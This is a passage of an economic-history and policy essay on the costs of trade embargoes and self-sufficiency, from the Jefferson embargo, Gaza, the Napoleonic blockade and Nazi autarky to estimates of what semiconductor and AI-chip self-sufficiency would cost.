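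Irwin's estimate uses prices during the embargo and an assumption about switching. Esposito's doesn't use embargo prices, but it depends on the model being right and on the elasticity being the same during the embargo as before it. The central results are close, but the methods share some trade data, so they don't fully confirm each other. Both also measure an incomplete closure. In a complete closure, with the share of spending on home goods rising from 83% to 100%, Esposito's elasticity would imply a loss of 6.8%.

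American factories had little time to replace imports during the fourteen-month embargo. Irwin cites an index of industrial production that fell by 17% in 1808, entirely because of declines in industries that depended on trade, such as shipbuilding and flour refining. Output in industries that competed with imports hardly changed. However, the index leaves out small workshops, and observers in Philadelphia reported growth in glass, cloth and chemicals.

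### The Gaza blockade

Israel and Egypt closed Gaza's borders to most goods in 2007, after Hamas took control of the territory. By 2009 exports had fallen 99% from their 2005–06 level, and non-energy imports had fallen about 75%. Food and medicine could still enter under restrictions, and fuel and electricity were almost unrestricted.

*When trade stops* (Etkes and Zimring, 2014) compares household spending and prices in Gaza in 2006 and 2009 with those in the West Bank, which was not under blockade. Prices and consumption in the two territories moved together before 2007, diverged during the blockade, and began to converge when Israel eased it. The comparison therefore removes changes that affected both places, such as rising world food prices.

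Under the blockade, the average household lost the equivalent of 14% to 27% of its previous spending. The upper figure is the extra money it would have needed to buy its old basket of goods at blockade prices, which overstates the loss because people switch to cheaper goods. The lower figure uses the basket it bought during the blockade, which understates the loss. Estimates that account for this switching range from 21% to 23%. Richer households lost more, even as a share of their spending.

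Gaza's factories did not expand to replace the missing imports, even though they faced less foreign competition. Employment fell by 33% in manufacturing and rose by 24% in services. Output per worker, after subtracting the cost of inputs, fell by 37% in manufacturing and by 20% overall. Most of the overall decline happened within industries, and only a small part came from workers moving into less productive jobs. Industries that had relied heavily on imported inputs, such as cloth for sewing workshops, could no longer get them and lost the most workers and productivity.

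Even when it includes imported inputs, the basic trade formula predicts that stopping all imports would have caused a loss of at most 10.1%. Ossa's version, which uses a separate elasticity for each industry, predicts 24.3%, but this would drop to 12.8% if every industry had the average elasticity. Etkes and Zimring don't take this as proof that the basic formula is wrong, because it describes an economy that has finished adjusting, and Gaza had only a few years to adjust.

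The comparison with the West Bank can't fully isolate the effect of the blockade. Different movements governed the two territories, and Israel carried out a three-week military operation in Gaza shortly before the 2009 data begin, although Etkes and Zimring find no lasting effect on prices or output. Smuggling through tunnels from Egypt softened the blockade by an unknown amount. Investment also fell by 80%, which left more resources for consumption at the time but fewer machines for later production. The fall in household spending in 2009 therefore probably understates the damage.

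### Napoleon's blockade and French cotton

All three estimates treat the end of trade as a loss. List argued that an infant industry can gain from it, and the best evidence for this comes from French cotton spinning. *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption* (Juhász 2018) studies Napoleon's attempt, from 1806, to keep British goods out of continental Europe. Napoleon's aim was to weaken Britain in war, so the protection did not depend on which French regions looked promising or lobbied for help.

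The blockade protected some regions much more than others. British traders could no longer ship directly to northern France, but they could smuggle goods in through Spain and the Mediterranean, where the British navy was strong. In a draft of the study, Juhász (2015) uses a shipping newspaper to reconstruct these routes and calculate how much longer the route from London to each French district became. She then compares this increase with the growth in the number of mechanical spindles, the machine parts that each spin one thread.

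The number of cotton spindles in the French Empire rose from 380,000 in 1803 to about 1.4 million in 1812, with the fastest growth along the English Channel. A district at the 75th percentile of protection is predicted to have added more capacity than one at the 25th, and the difference is about equal to the average district's total capacity in 1812. Wool spinning and leather tanning, which traded less with Britain, show no such pattern, so a general boom in the north is unlikely to explain the growth.

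The advantage lasted after the blockade ended. For each extra spindle a district had in 1812 because of protection, it had about 3 more in 1840 and 5 or 6 more in 1887. The better-protected regions also had higher industrial output per person into the second half of the nineteenth century, but not later.

Several conditions made this possible:

- **Knowledge.** French spinners already had British designs and some British engineers, but needed practice in using the machines. Britain banned exports of the machines and the emigration of skilled workers until 1843.
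- **Cheap entry.** An early spinning machine cost about seven weeks of a spinner's wages. In the first years of the disruption, most of the growth came from new firms, and most French mills probably needed neither steam nor water power.
- **Imported inputs.** France could still buy raw cotton from the Americas and the eastern Mediterranean, although the war and Napoleon's tariffs made it much more expensive.
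- **A suitable starting point.** Before mechanisation, the French and British cotton industries had been similar in size and methods.

France kept tariffs and other barriers against British cotton goods after 1815, so protection did not end with the blockade. Pseudoerasmus (2016), in *The Napoleonic blockade & the infant industry argument*, a critique by a pseudonymous economic-history blogger, points out that French spinning was still strikingly backward around 1860 and partly blames continued protection. As evidence that some firms became competitive, Juhász notes that French cotton exports grew substantially after the wars, even relative to Britain's. But her main comparison is between French regions, and it can't show whether France as a whole gained, because southern mills closed while northern ones grew and she doesn't add up what higher yarn prices cost weavers and their customers.

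### What carries over to chips

French spinners no longer faced foreign competition but could still import cotton, whereas Gaza's factories also lost access to foreign inputs. A country that can't buy foreign accelerators but can still import lithography machines and high-bandwidth memory is closer to the French case. If it loses access to the machines and memory as well, its chip industry may shrink despite being protected from foreign competition.

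The French case is still a weak guide to whether a protected chip industry would catch up. Hundreds of people could afford to try spinning, and the failure of one mill mattered little. Few firms can afford a new fab, so a government may have to rely on one of them. Juhász warns in an interview with Smith (2018, *Testing the infant-industry argument*) that such protection makes sense only for countries behind the technological frontier. She also thinks multinational firms now spread technology and skills more easily than in Napoleon's time. Her first point excludes American chip design but not American foundries, which are behind TSMC. Her second point applies less to China, because export controls restrict the transfer of machines and skills much as Britain's bans did.

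The percentages in the table can't serve as estimates for chips. They describe the loss of nearly all trade, mostly in simple goods such as cloth, flour and furniture, while a chip embargo would stop one product that many other industries need. The American and Gazan figures also cover only the first few years, when people could still use imported equipment they already owned.

The studies estimate what a country loses without trade, not how secure it is. They don't estimate how likely a cut-off is or how much damage home production would prevent, and the insurance calculation requires both. Japan's rulers closed the country against a perceived foreign threat, but isolation probably made it less secure in the end, since they then had too little military strength to keep it closed. The American embargo was meant to make Britain change its policy, but it failed. The House of Representatives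 approved the embargo by 82 votes to 45, but fourteen months later voted 82 to 33 against keeping it. A government that cuts off trade also suffers economic losses at home, which can limit how long an embargo lasts and therefore how much home capacity its target needs.

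## Earlier self-sufficiency programmes in fuel and computers

A country that expects an embargo to collapse after fourteen months can live largely off its stocks, but Nazi Germany prepared for a blockade as long as a world war. The Allied blockade of 1914 to 1918 had cut off Germany's food imports, and Evans, in *Autarky*, puts the deaths from hunger and related diseases at 600,000. Many Germans blamed the blockade for the strikes and revolution of 1918. Harrison and Voth (2025), in *War of attrition*, argue that this memory could have discouraged Hitler's government from another war but instead led it to bet on autarky.

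Germany was also short of foreign currency. Its exports were shrinking, and its gold and currency reserves fell by more than half in 1934. Even before any blockade, making goods from its own coal or wood saved foreign currency that it needed for rearmament.

### Petrol and rubber from coal

German chemists had found two ways to make petrol from coal before Hitler took power. Coal contains much less hydrogen than petrol, so hydrogenation adds hydrogen to coal or coal tar at 400 to 600°C and 200 to 700 times atmospheric pressure, using a catalyst. In the Fischer-Tropsch process, steam breaks the coal down into carbon monoxide and hydrogen, which a catalyst recombines into a synthetic crude oil. Krammer (1978), in *Fueling the Third Reich*, explains that the government favoured hydrogenation mainly because it could produce aviation petrol. The chemical company IG Farben, which owned the process,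 also had a great deal of influence. Stranges, in *Germany's Synthetic Fuel Industry 1927-45*, counts twelve hydrogenation plants and nine Fischer-Tropsch plants by the end of the war.

In 1936 Hitler put Hermann Göring, the head of the air force, in charge of a Four Year Plan to make the economy ready for war. It promised complete independence in fuel within eighteen months. Ten new hydrogenation plants were to cost 1.15 billion marks.

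Synthetic oil cost several times as much as imported oil, according to Krammer, so the plants could survive only behind a high tariff. *Fischer-Tropsch Synthesis, Catalysts and Catalysis, Vol. 163* records that the duty on oil rose to 129 marks a tonne in 1930. By the end of 1936 the duty on petrol was 271 marks a tonne, which let German producers charge up to that much more than the import price. The government also guaranteed IG Farben a price and a market for ten years.

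Companies that made artificial fibre were less willing to expand. *The beginnings of Nazi autarky policy* (Scherner, 2008) finds that they would build only as much capacity as they expected to need once Germany allowed free imports of cotton and wool again. The government didn't force them to build more, and its attempt to pressure them by setting up new suppliers had little success. In effect, the companies were applying Mill's test and doubted that much of the new industry would pass it.

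The programme's output grew quickly, but from a low base. In the table, the fuel figures come from Becker (1981), in *The role of synthetic fuel in World War II Germany*, and the rubber figures are official statistics reproduced by Schmelzing (2017), in *Did Raw Material Shortages Decide World War Two?*

| | Synthetic output around 1938–39 | Share of German supply | Synthetic output in 1943 | Share of German supply |
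|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liquid fuel | 10 million barrels | 22% | 36 million barrels | just over 50% |
| Rubber | 22,000 tonnes | 22% | 120,000 tonnes | 94% |

The plan first called for 36 million barrels of fuel a year by October 1938, a level the synthetic plants reached five years late. In 1938 Göring asked for almost 88 million barrels a year by 1942–43, but his planners had to cut this to 68 million because the country didn't have enough steel for the plants. Tank and aircraft factories needed the same steel. When war broke out, seven hydrogenation plants were running, construction was well advanced on three more, and it had barely begun on another two.

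Meanwhile, Evans reports that Germany's imports of iron ore rose from 4.5 million tonnes in 1933 to 21 million in 1938, and that its aluminium factories still depended on foreign materials. By 1939 Germany grew enough potatoes and sugar but imported 15% of its food and was particularly short of fats. Artificial fibres made up 43% of the material in military uniforms.

The fuel programme also relied on foreign knowledge. Aviation petrol needed a lead additive to stop it igniting too early in the engine, and Germany licensed the additive from an American company in 1935. IG Farben acknowledged in 1944 that it could make the additive only because Americans had built plants for it shortly before the war. Germany could keep using this knowledge after the Americans became its enemies. A fab with imported machines is less secure, because it still needs the supplier's spare parts and engineers.

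### How the remaining gap became an argument for conquest

In November 1937 Hitler told his senior commanders that Germany could not maintain autarky, either in food or in the economy as a whole, and that only force would solve its problem. Evans thinks Hitler had planned a war of conquest from the beginning and always saw autarky as a temporary measure to supply the army until it had seized land in the east. On this view, the shortages made Hitler's existing aim of conquest seem more urgent.

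The historian Adam Tooze gives them a larger role in *The Wages of Destruction* (2006). Reviewing the book in *Did Economics Cause World War II?*, Gordon (2008) considers its account of land hunger the most important contribution. Germany had 2.1 hectares of farmland per farm worker, compared with 12.8 in the United States. But Poland had only 1.8, so annexing it would help German farmers only if the Poles were removed. German planners intended to drive as many as 45 million people off the land in eastern Europe and expected most of them to die.

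Gordon objects that Tooze, like the Nazis, misread the figures. Germany had too many farm workers for its land, while its factories were short of labour. It could have moved peasants into industry and mechanised the farms they left.

Oil was a more immediate reason to attack. In May 1941 the High Command calculated that the armed forces needed 7.25 million barrels a month, but that imports and home production supplied only 5.35 million. Stocks would run out by August. Becker considers this shortfall a major reason for the invasion of the Soviet Union in June, although the Soviet Union was then selling oil to Germany.

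The invasion used more fuel than any earlier campaign and brought in very little. German troops captured the Maikop oil field in August 1942, but Soviet forces had wrecked it, and the Germans left five months later without getting any oil from it. They took about 4.7 million barrels from all of the Soviet Union during the war. Becker estimates that they would have received the same amount under their 1939 treaty.

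Conquest as a whole brought Germany large resources, but mostly from the west. Harrison and Voth cite an estimate that occupied and dependent Europe contributed 93.6 billion marks, nearly a year of Germany's pre-war output. Only a tenth of this came from the occupied east.

Home capacity may make a country's government more willing to start a war, which complicates the idea that such capacity deters embargoes. Germany's synthetic fuel made a long war look possible, and the war brought on the blockade. The extra price of the petrol was trivial compared with the cost of the war.

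### How long the substitutes lasted

The blockade that began in September 1939 stopped Germany's overseas oil imports, which had supplied about 60% of its needs the year before. According to Krammer, the most optimistic German estimate was that the available motor fuel would last 5.2 months and the diesel 3.2 months. Yet Germany avoided a serious breakdown in supply until the spring of 1944.

Synthetic fuel was only part of the reason. Romania increased its deliveries from 2.8 million barrels in 1938 to 13 million in 1941 and kept them near that level for two years. Civilians also gave up most of their petrol. Their monthly use fell from about 200,000 tonnes before the war to 71,000 in the spring of 1940 and less than 24,000 in 1944. Tens of thousands of cars and trucks ran on gas from burning wood or coal.

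Allied bombers attacked the hydrogenation plants on 12 May 1944, and by the end of June aviation fuel output had fallen by 90%. The German air force soon had to send pilots into combat with a third of the training they needed. According to Maxwell Air Force Base's *WWII Allied 'Oil Plan' devastates German POL production*, the raids also cut nitrogen output, causing shortages of munitions, fertiliser and synthetic rubber.

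Germany replaced fuel imported by tanker with fuel from a dozen large plants, which made it less dependent on shipping but concentrated its supply within range of enemy aircraft. Stokes (1985), in *The Oil Industry in Nazi Germany, 1936–1945*, lists this concentration among the reasons for both the industry's success and its collapse. A country that makes all its accelerators in one or two fabs would be similarly vulnerable in a war.

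Historians disagree about how much damage the attacks on the plants did. Krammer cites post-war estimates that the raids destroyed only 13% of productive capacity, and thinks the breakdown of transport did more to stop fuel reaching the army. Harrison and Voth also consider the attacks on railways and canals decisive for war production as a whole. In *The Combined Bomber Offensive's Destruction of Germany's Refined-Fuels Industry*, Parramore discusses a revisionist view that the credit belongs to the ground forces that captured the sources of oil. All three explanations could be partly right, because Germany lost its Romanian oil, its railways and much of its synthetic output within a few months.

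Historians disagree about whether raw materials limited the German war effort before 1944. Tooze thinks they did. Richard Overy puts more blame on poor management, which left factories making too many versions of each weapon to an unnecessarily high standard. Schmelzing argues that Germany's supply of rubber, at least, was comfortable from late 1941 to the spring of 1944. He adds plunder, unrecorded imports and production in occupied countries to the official figures, which raises the total for 1942 from about 125,000 tonnes to 207,000.

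That estimate is probably too high. It includes the output of tyre factories in occupied France, which Schmelzing says used German synthetic rubber. He subtracts such deliveries from his Italian figures but doesn't mention doing so for France, so he may have counted some of the rubber twice. Even if the total is right, it doesn't show that autarky worked, because about half the rubber came from outside Germany's own plants. Germany also still wanted natural rubber for aircraft tyres, which were hard to make from synthetic rubber.

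The United States, by contrast, had prepared little before Japan's conquests in 1942 cut off 90% of its natural rubber. The United States made about 3,800 tonnes of synthetic rubber that year and 185,000 tonnes in 1943, well above the output of Germany's plants. But its needs were much larger than Germany's, and supplies met less than a quarter of them at the end of 1943 and 70% in 1944. Germany's early start therefore gave it an advantage of two or three years. At that time, a rich country with a strong chemical industry could build most of what it needed after the cut-off, while it rationed tyres and used up its stocks. Doing this with an advanced fab would be harder, because it takes years of practice.

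Britain was far less self-sufficient in food than Germany in the Second World War, yet it fed its people better. Before the war it imported more than three-quarters of its wheat and flour, fats, butter, cheese and sugar. Food imports had halved by 1942, but calories per person stayed about the same because farmers ploughed up grassland and people ate more bread and potatoes. Harrison and Voth point out that some countries that began the war nearly self-sufficient struggled to feed themselves because they were poorer and had less inessential consumption to give up. Britain also had a navy that kept the Atlantic open and an ally on the other side. A low self-sufficiency rate is less dangerous for a country that can cut inessential consumption and buy from other suppliers.

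### Soviet copies and Brazilian computers

The Soviet Union started its computer industry with its own designs. In the late 1960s it decided to copy IBM's System/360, a family of computers announced in 1964 that could all run the same programs. Copying it would give Soviet users access to a large amount of existing software. The first Soviet versions appeared in the early 1970s, when IBM was already selling the System/360's successor.

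The Soviet lag in copying Intel's microprocessors also grew, from about five years to about seven. Intel introduced its 8080 in 1974, and a Soviet copy was in use by 1979. Intel's 8086 followed in 1978, but Soviet engineers finished their copy only around 1985, the year Intel released the 386, which was two generations newer.

Copying a chip causes a delay, because work can't begin until the original is on sale. Engineers must then take the chip apart layer by layer, work out how it functions and find a way to make it with their own equipment. This gets harder as chips become more complicated, and even a perfect drawing of a chip doesn't show how its maker achieved a good yield. Western export controls also made it hard for Soviet factories to buy the best machines. Soviet engineers got better at reproducing old designs but had less practice in deciding what to develop next.

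The policy partly achieved its purpose, since the Soviet Union could make electronics for its missiles, aircraft and computers without permission from the West. Planners set prices and decided who received the machines, so a meaningful price gap for users can't be calculated.

Harvard International Review's *Silicon Sovereignty* treats Soviet autarky as a warning for today's chip programmes, citing the fall in Soviet growth to less than 2.5% in 1962 and 1963. This is weak evidence about chips because the slowdown came before the decision to copy IBM, and the Soviet economy differed from a market economy in much more than its trade policy. The dates of the Soviet copies are better evidence, although Soviet industry might also have fallen behind with its own designs.

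Brazil tried to develop a computer industry within a market economy. From the 1970s its government reserved the small-computer market for Brazilian-owned firms and left larger machines mainly to multinationals such as IBM. In 1981 Brazilian firms had about two-fifths of computer sales, and multinationals had the rest, mostly with machines they assembled in Brazil. A 1984 law strengthened the market reserve, which lasted until the early 1990s.

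Luzio and Greenstein (1995), in *Measuring the performance of a protected infant industry*, compare Brazilian microcomputers with those on the international market. They use a hedonic method, estimating how much each feature adds to the price and then calculating what buyers pay for a given level of performance. Comparing prices alone would be misleading because a cheap computer may also be slow.

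Brazilian firms improved quickly, but more slowly than their potential foreign competitors. The best combination of price and performance in Brazil was usually at least three years behind the international market, and sometimes five. Protection cost Brazilian buyers close to $20 in lost benefits for every $100 they spent on microcomputers. A chart based on the same study, Macmillan's *Computer Prices in the United States and Brazil, 1982–1992*, shows the price of computing power falling very rapidly in both countries, but further in the United States.

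Brazil's infant computer industry wasn't catching up with foreign producers, although it looked successful when viewed in isolation because its products got better and cheaper every year.

The reserve wouldn't have protected Brazil from an embargo either. Brazilian firms built many copies of Apple and IBM computers around imported microprocessors, so they had some independence in design and assembly but none in the most important component. Brazil paid for the policy but never faced a cut-off that would have shown how little protection it gave.

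### Why the East Asian programmes did better

Japan, South Korea and Taiwan also gave chip firms extensive state support. They combined it with foreign technology and sales to foreign customers, who could buy elsewhere if the chips were poor.

Japan was the most protectionist of the three. It restricted imports of chips and foreign investment in chipmaking until the mid-1970s. When the American firm Texas Instruments wanted to manufacture there, the government made it license its patents to Japanese companies first. From 1976 to 1980 the government paid about 40% of the cost of a joint research programme for five large electronics firms, including NEC, Hitachi and Toshiba. The firms shared research on manufacturing methods but competed to sell the products. By the late 1980s Japanese firms had about half of world chip sales.

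South Korea's Samsung entered the DRAM market in 1983. It licensed a design from Micron, got manufacturing help from the Japanese firm Sharp and hired Korean engineers who had worked in the United States. Its first chips were three or four years behind the leaders, about as far behind as Brazilian computers were. It lost money for several years when memory prices collapsed, but the rest of the Samsung group could cover the losses, and the government helped with cheap credit. By the early 1990s Samsung was among the first to develop each new generation of DRAM.

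Taiwan started with a manufacturing process that was already old. In 1976 a government research institute licensed it from RCA, an American electronics company, and sent engineers to the United States to learn it. The institute then helped set up two companies, UMC in 1980 and TSMC in 1987. The Dutch company Philips took more than a quarter of TSMC's shares and supplied technology, and most of TSMC's early customers were abroad.

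Besides giving firms more practice, exports showed governments whether their support was working. A Brazilian firm could fall further behind and still keep its customers, because they had no alternative. But a DRAM buyer in California would switch suppliers as soon as Samsung's chips became too expensive or unreliable. DRAM suited this strategy well because chips from different makers were largely interchangeable and a newcomer could win orders on price.

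These successes don't prove that any country can do the same. People remember these cases because they worked, and all three countries were American allies with access to American technology and customers. Goldberg and co-authors, who compare chip policies across countries, also stress the importance of cross-border technology transfer. A country under export controls can subsidise its firms as Taiwan did, but it can't send its engineers to learn the process from the leader. If its government also shuts out imports, its firms are no longer tested by foreign competition.

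None of the three became self-sufficient. Their firms became important in a few stages of production and relied on foreign suppliers for the rest. Other countries came to depend on them, which gave them some security, but they could still lose essential imports.

### A fixed standard and a moving frontier

German chemists had to reproduce petrol, which already existed and changed slowly, whereas a method of making leading chips is out of date within a few years. Once a plant could make petrol that suited an engine, it could make the same petrol for years. South Africa, which also feared being cut off from oil, opened a large Fischer-Tropsch plant in 1980, 57 years after the process was invented.

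Suppose that the best accelerators double in speed every two years, roughly the step from Nvidia's H100 of 2022 to its B200 of 2024. This is an improvement of 41% a year. A home industry that starts six years behind makes chips with an eighth of the leader's speed. If $R_0$ is this starting ratio, the ratio after $t$ years is

$R(t) = R_0 \left(\frac{1+g_h}{1+g_f}\right)^t$

where $g_h$ is the yearly improvement at home and $g_f$ the improvement at the frontier. With a fixed standard, $g_f$ is zero, and any steady progress eventually closes the gap. With a moving one, the home industry must improve faster than the leader.

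| Yearly improvement at home | Years to match today's leading chip | Share of the leader's speed after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 7.9 | 5% |
| 41% | 6.0 | 13% |
| 50% | 5.1 | 23% |
| 74% | 3.8 | 99% |

An industry that starts six years behind the leader and improves by 30% a year would match today's best chip in about eight years. By then, the leader's best chip would be sixteen times as fast as today's, and the industry would be eight years behind. Harvard International Review reports that Huawei plans to double computing power with each new release. Whether that narrows the gap with Nvidia depends on how often Huawei releases chips and how fast Nvidia improves.

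The German programme did worst in aviation petrol, where the standard rose during the 1930s. Petrol's octane rating measures how far an engine can compress it before it ignites by itself, and higher compression gives more power. German fuel reached 87 with the lead additive. In 1935 American refiners found a way to make 100-octane fuel in large quantities, and the British and American air forces had begun using it by 1939. According to Becker, the better fuel made it possible for aircraft to fly 15% faster and 10,000 feet higher. Germany could make this type of fuel only by a more complicated and expensive method, and had two small test plants for it when the war began. Krammer lists a German grade with an octane rating of 95, but Becker maintains that the German air force never had fuel equal to its opponents'.

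The cost of foreign oil could change too. Germany's surviving hydrogenation plants were refining imported crude soon after the war, and by 1964 they could not compete even at that. They had met a fixed technical standard, but they did not develop from an infant industry into a competitive one.

A developer can partly make up for slow AI chips by using more of them, whereas extra low-octane fuel won't make an aircraft engine more powerful. With the example's six-year lag, the developer would need eight domestic chips to match the rated speed of one leading chip. If each used as much electricity as the leading chip, the power bill would be eight times as high. The developer would also need more high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and faster connections between chips, and would lose some speed in coordinating them. A rich government may accept these higher costs for a few important systems, but not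 for every company that uses AI.

The frontier matters less for some other chips. A missile designed around a particular processor needs copies of that processor, and the chip that controls a car window can stay the same for a decade. Self-sufficiency in these chips resembles the German fuel programme, because the government knows what it has to produce and can estimate the cost. For leading accelerators, the government has to keep paying for new generations without knowing in advance how good they will have to be.

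## Estimates of what chip self-sufficiency costs and insures against

The best-known estimate of what chip self-sufficiency would cost comes from *Strengthening the Global Semiconductor Value Chain* (Varas, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2021), a report by the consulting firm BCG and the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), the American industry's trade body. It calculated that if every region of the world supplied itself, the investment would total about $1 trillion, running costs would rise by up to $125 billion a year, and chips would cost 35% to 65% more. *The Costs of U.S.-China Semiconductor Decoupling*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites the estimate to argue that moving the whole supply chain home would be economically unfeasible.

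### Where the trillion dollars comes from

Varas and colleagues divide the world into four regions: the Americas, China, Europe with the Middle East and Africa, and the rest of Asia. In their scenario, each region has its own firms at every stage, from design software to packaging, and enough capacity to meet all of its 2019 consumption. World chip sales that year were $412 billion.

| Stage | Investment | Extra cost per year |
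|---|---|---|
| Design, design software and equipment | $130–400 billion | $33–105 billion |
| Materials | $15–40 billion | $5–10 billion |
| Fabs and packaging plants | $755–785 billion | $7–10 billion |
| Total | $900–1,225 billion | $45–125 billion |

Most of the investment would go into factories, and most of the extra running cost into research. New designers and toolmakers would need 5 to 15 years of research before they had anything to sell, and would then have to keep spending to stay current. The cost estimates vary mainly with the number of firms each region would have at each stage, which is one in the low figures and three in the high figures. In the cheaper version, a region that refused imports would have no other supplier if its only chipmaker had a fire.

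The price increase covers both the investment and the extra running costs. The running costs alone are 11% to 30% of 2019 sales, while the price increase is 35% to 65%, which would bring in $144 billion to $268 billion a year. The difference is about enough to recover the investment over nine years, without interest. This yearly total is more useful than the trillion-dollar investment figure for judging self-sufficiency as insurance, because insurance premiums are also yearly costs.

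Several omissions make the estimate too low. Varas and colleagues assume that firms would keep their present cost structures even though each would serve a smaller market. They leave out failed research programmes. They also expect the new plants, which would add 40% to existing capacity, to cause severe overcapacity, but they assume that the industry eventually recovers.

SIA had an interest in the result. Two of the four named authors worked for it, and its members, who account for 98% of the American industry's revenue, sell worldwide and stood to gain from subsidies for American plants. The report recommends open trade and $50 billion of federal incentives, which would pay for 19 new American fabs over ten years. That sum looks modest next to a trillion dollars. SIA's interest doesn't make the calculation wrong, but it may explain why the report gives so much prominence to a scenario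 that Varas and colleagues call more a theoretical concept than an attainable goal.

The same report contains a less extreme scenario, in which American chip companies have all their products made in the United States. These companies had 49% of world sales, while the United States had 12% of world manufacturing capacity. Moving production would raise their costs by about 15%. Reshoring is much cheaper than autarky because the new fabs could still buy the best machines and materials from anywhere.

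Even the 15% overstates the cost to the world as a whole, because subsidies shift part of a fab's cost to taxpayers without reducing it. A fab costs its owner 25% to 50% more over ten years in the United States than in Asia, and Varas and colleagues attribute 40% to 70% of that gap to more generous Asian subsidies.

### Updating the estimate

A more recent comparison also suggests that location raises costs moderately. McKinsey Global Institute's *Semiconductors etching the new map of strategic supply* models identical fabs in Taiwan, China, Germany and the United States, each making 400,000 wafers of 28nm chips a year. A German wafer costs about $4,000. Subsidies covering half the investment would reduce this to about $3,000, close to the cost in Taiwan.

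Labour makes up less than a tenth of the Taiwanese cost but accounts for about half of the gap with the United States. Construction accounts for another 30% to 40%. A fab building costs at least twice as much in Europe or the United States as in Taiwan. Production in Europe and the United States usually starts more than 24 months after construction begins, compared with 12 to 16 months in Taiwan and China. A newcomer also competes with older fabs that have largely paid off their machines and have had years to improve their yields.

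Equipment and materials account for about 60% of the Taiwanese cost and hardly differ in price between countries, because the same few suppliers sell to everyone. A self-sufficient region would have to replace those suppliers, so McKinsey's comparison gives the cost of reshoring but is little help in estimating the cost of self-sufficiency. It also covers an old process node, so actual costs at new plants, such as TSMC's in Arizona, are a better guide to the cost of making AI accelerators.

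Demand has changed much more than relative costs. *Global Semiconductor Market records exceptional growth in Q2 2026* (2026), from the industry's statistics organisation, WSTS, puts chip sales for 2026 at $1,655 billion, four times the 2019 figure. Multiplying the SIA and BCG investment by four would give $3.6 trillion to $4.9 trillion.

That would be far too much, because a fab's size depends on how many wafers it processes, not on the price of its chips. Gartner (2026), a market-research firm, expects memory revenue to rise from $220 billion in 2025 to $837 billion in 2026, while revenue from all other chips rises only from $589 billion to $718 billion. Memory makers can't almost quadruple their output in a year, so most of the increase must come from higher prices. Deloitte's *Semiconductor industry outlook* estimates that chip revenue grew by 22% in 2025 but wafer shipments by only 5.4%.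 Deloitte expects AI chips to bring in about half of the industry's revenue in 2026, although they make up fewer than 20 million of the roughly one trillion chips sold each year.

If wafer output had grown by 5.4% every year since 2019, the world would need about 45% more capacity in 2026 than in 2019. Scaling the original estimate by this amount gives an investment of $1.3 trillion to $1.8 trillion and a total yearly cost of $210 billion to $390 billion, with a midpoint of about $300 billion. These figures are rough because they don't account for more expensive machines, and the growth rate of a single year may not represent the whole period.

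Higher prices would also reduce chip use. *Economic Consequences of Section 232 Tariffs on Semiconductor Imports* (2026), from ITIF, another Washington think tank, assumes that a 1% rise in the price of computing and communications equipment reduces purchases by 1.15%. If chips make up a quarter of a device's price, a 50% rise in chip prices would make the device 12.5% more expensive and reduce purchases by about 13%. The drop would be larger for AI servers, because chips account for most of their price.

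### What foundries learn from one another

SIA and BCG left out the efficiency that firms would lose by serving smaller markets. *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues, 2024, revised February 2026) provides a way to estimate part of that loss. It uses 17,089 responses to a quarterly survey of companies that design chips and pay foundries to make them. The responses cover 2004 to 2019 and about a fifth of all wafers that such companies bought. They include the price, the number of wafers, technical features and the foundry's country, but not the foundry's name. The study excludes memory chips.

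The survey contains prices but not costs, so Goldberg and colleagues infer costs from a model. They estimate how strongly buyers respond to price, which shows how large a markup a foundry could charge. They also account for the possibility that a foundry may accept a lower profit now to win orders and gain experience. They calculate that the price of Taiwanese wafers would typically have been 9% higher without this incentive.

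They then adjust the inferred costs for wages, chip features, the process node, the date and the foundry's experience. If a country's costs are still unusually low, they interpret the difference as a production subsidy. China doesn't stand out on this measure. Compared with Taiwan, average costs were 4.3% lower in the United States, 6.3% lower in China and 6.8% lower in Japan.

This method measures subsidies indirectly, so cheap electricity or good management would look like government support. It could also miss grants for research or fab construction, which don't change the cost of making one more wafer.

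To measure learning, Goldberg and colleagues assume that unit cost is proportional to $H^{-0.364}$, where $H$ is a foundry's experience with one technology:

$H = 1 + Y_{own} + 0.179\,Y_{other} + 0.138\,Y_{foreign}$

Here $Y_{own}$ is the foundry's past output of that technology, $Y_{other}$ is its past output of other technologies, and $Y_{foreign}$ is foreign foundries' past output of the same technology. All three numbers in these formulas are estimates from the data. A wafer made abroad adds about a seventh as much experience as one made at home. Doubling $H$ reduces cost by $1 - 2^{-0.364}$, or 22.3%, with a 95% confidence interval of 16.4% to 27.9%.

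The result depends heavily on learning across borders. If foundries could learn only from their own output of the same technology, the estimated rate would be 4.5%. Adding their experience with other technologies raises it to 12.4%. The rest of the increase comes from the prices that newcomers charged. When Chinese foundries began making 90nm chips, they charged much less than the Taiwanese and Japanese pioneers, and their prices then fell slowly, so considered alone, these foundries appear to have learned little. Goldberg and colleagues infer that the foundries started with knowledge gained from others. The study can't rule out that the Chinese government instead subsidised the first years of production, but newcomers in other countries also entered at low prices.

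With a learning rate of 22%, splitting the world market into four equal, closed blocs would cost somewhat more than with the round 20% used earlier. Each bloc would be two doublings of experience behind a single world producer, so its unit cost would be higher by a factor of

$\frac{1}{(1-0.22)^2} = 1.64$

which is an increase of 64%. The two ends of the confidence interval give 43% and 92%.

If knowledge still crossed borders, each bloc's experience would equal its own quarter of world output plus 0.138 times the other three-quarters, ignoring experience with other technologies. That is 35% of the single producer's experience instead of 25%, and the bloc's unit cost would be 46% higher than the single producer's. Most of the penalty therefore comes from dividing production, and stopping the flow of knowledge between four equal blocs adds only about 13% to their costs.

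Small producers lose much more from isolation, because foreign experience makes up a larger part of what they know:

| Producer's share of world output | Rise in unit cost if it stops learning from abroad |
|---|---|
| 70% | 2% |
| 25% | 13% |
| 10% | 34% |
| 5% | 60% |

Isolation also seems to be hardest on newcomers. Goldberg and colleagues reviewed how the industry developed in each major producing country and found that, outside the United States, it always depended on substantial foreign technology. Firms obtained the technology through licences, foreign investment, joint research and recruitment. The SIA and BCG estimate includes $130 billion to $400 billion, for all the regions together, to develop local designs, software and machines. It assumes that this spending would let latecomers build an industry without substantial foreign technology, which none has done before.

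The 64% applies to manufacturing cost, which is a small part of an accelerator's price. If the whole $6,400 cost of producing an Nvidia B200 rose by 64% and Nvidia kept the same profit on each chip, the price would rise by only 13% to 16%. Existing knowledge would also remain after the borders closed, so the penalty would build up gradually as each bloc had to learn every new process node separately.

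### What a Taiwan disruption might cost

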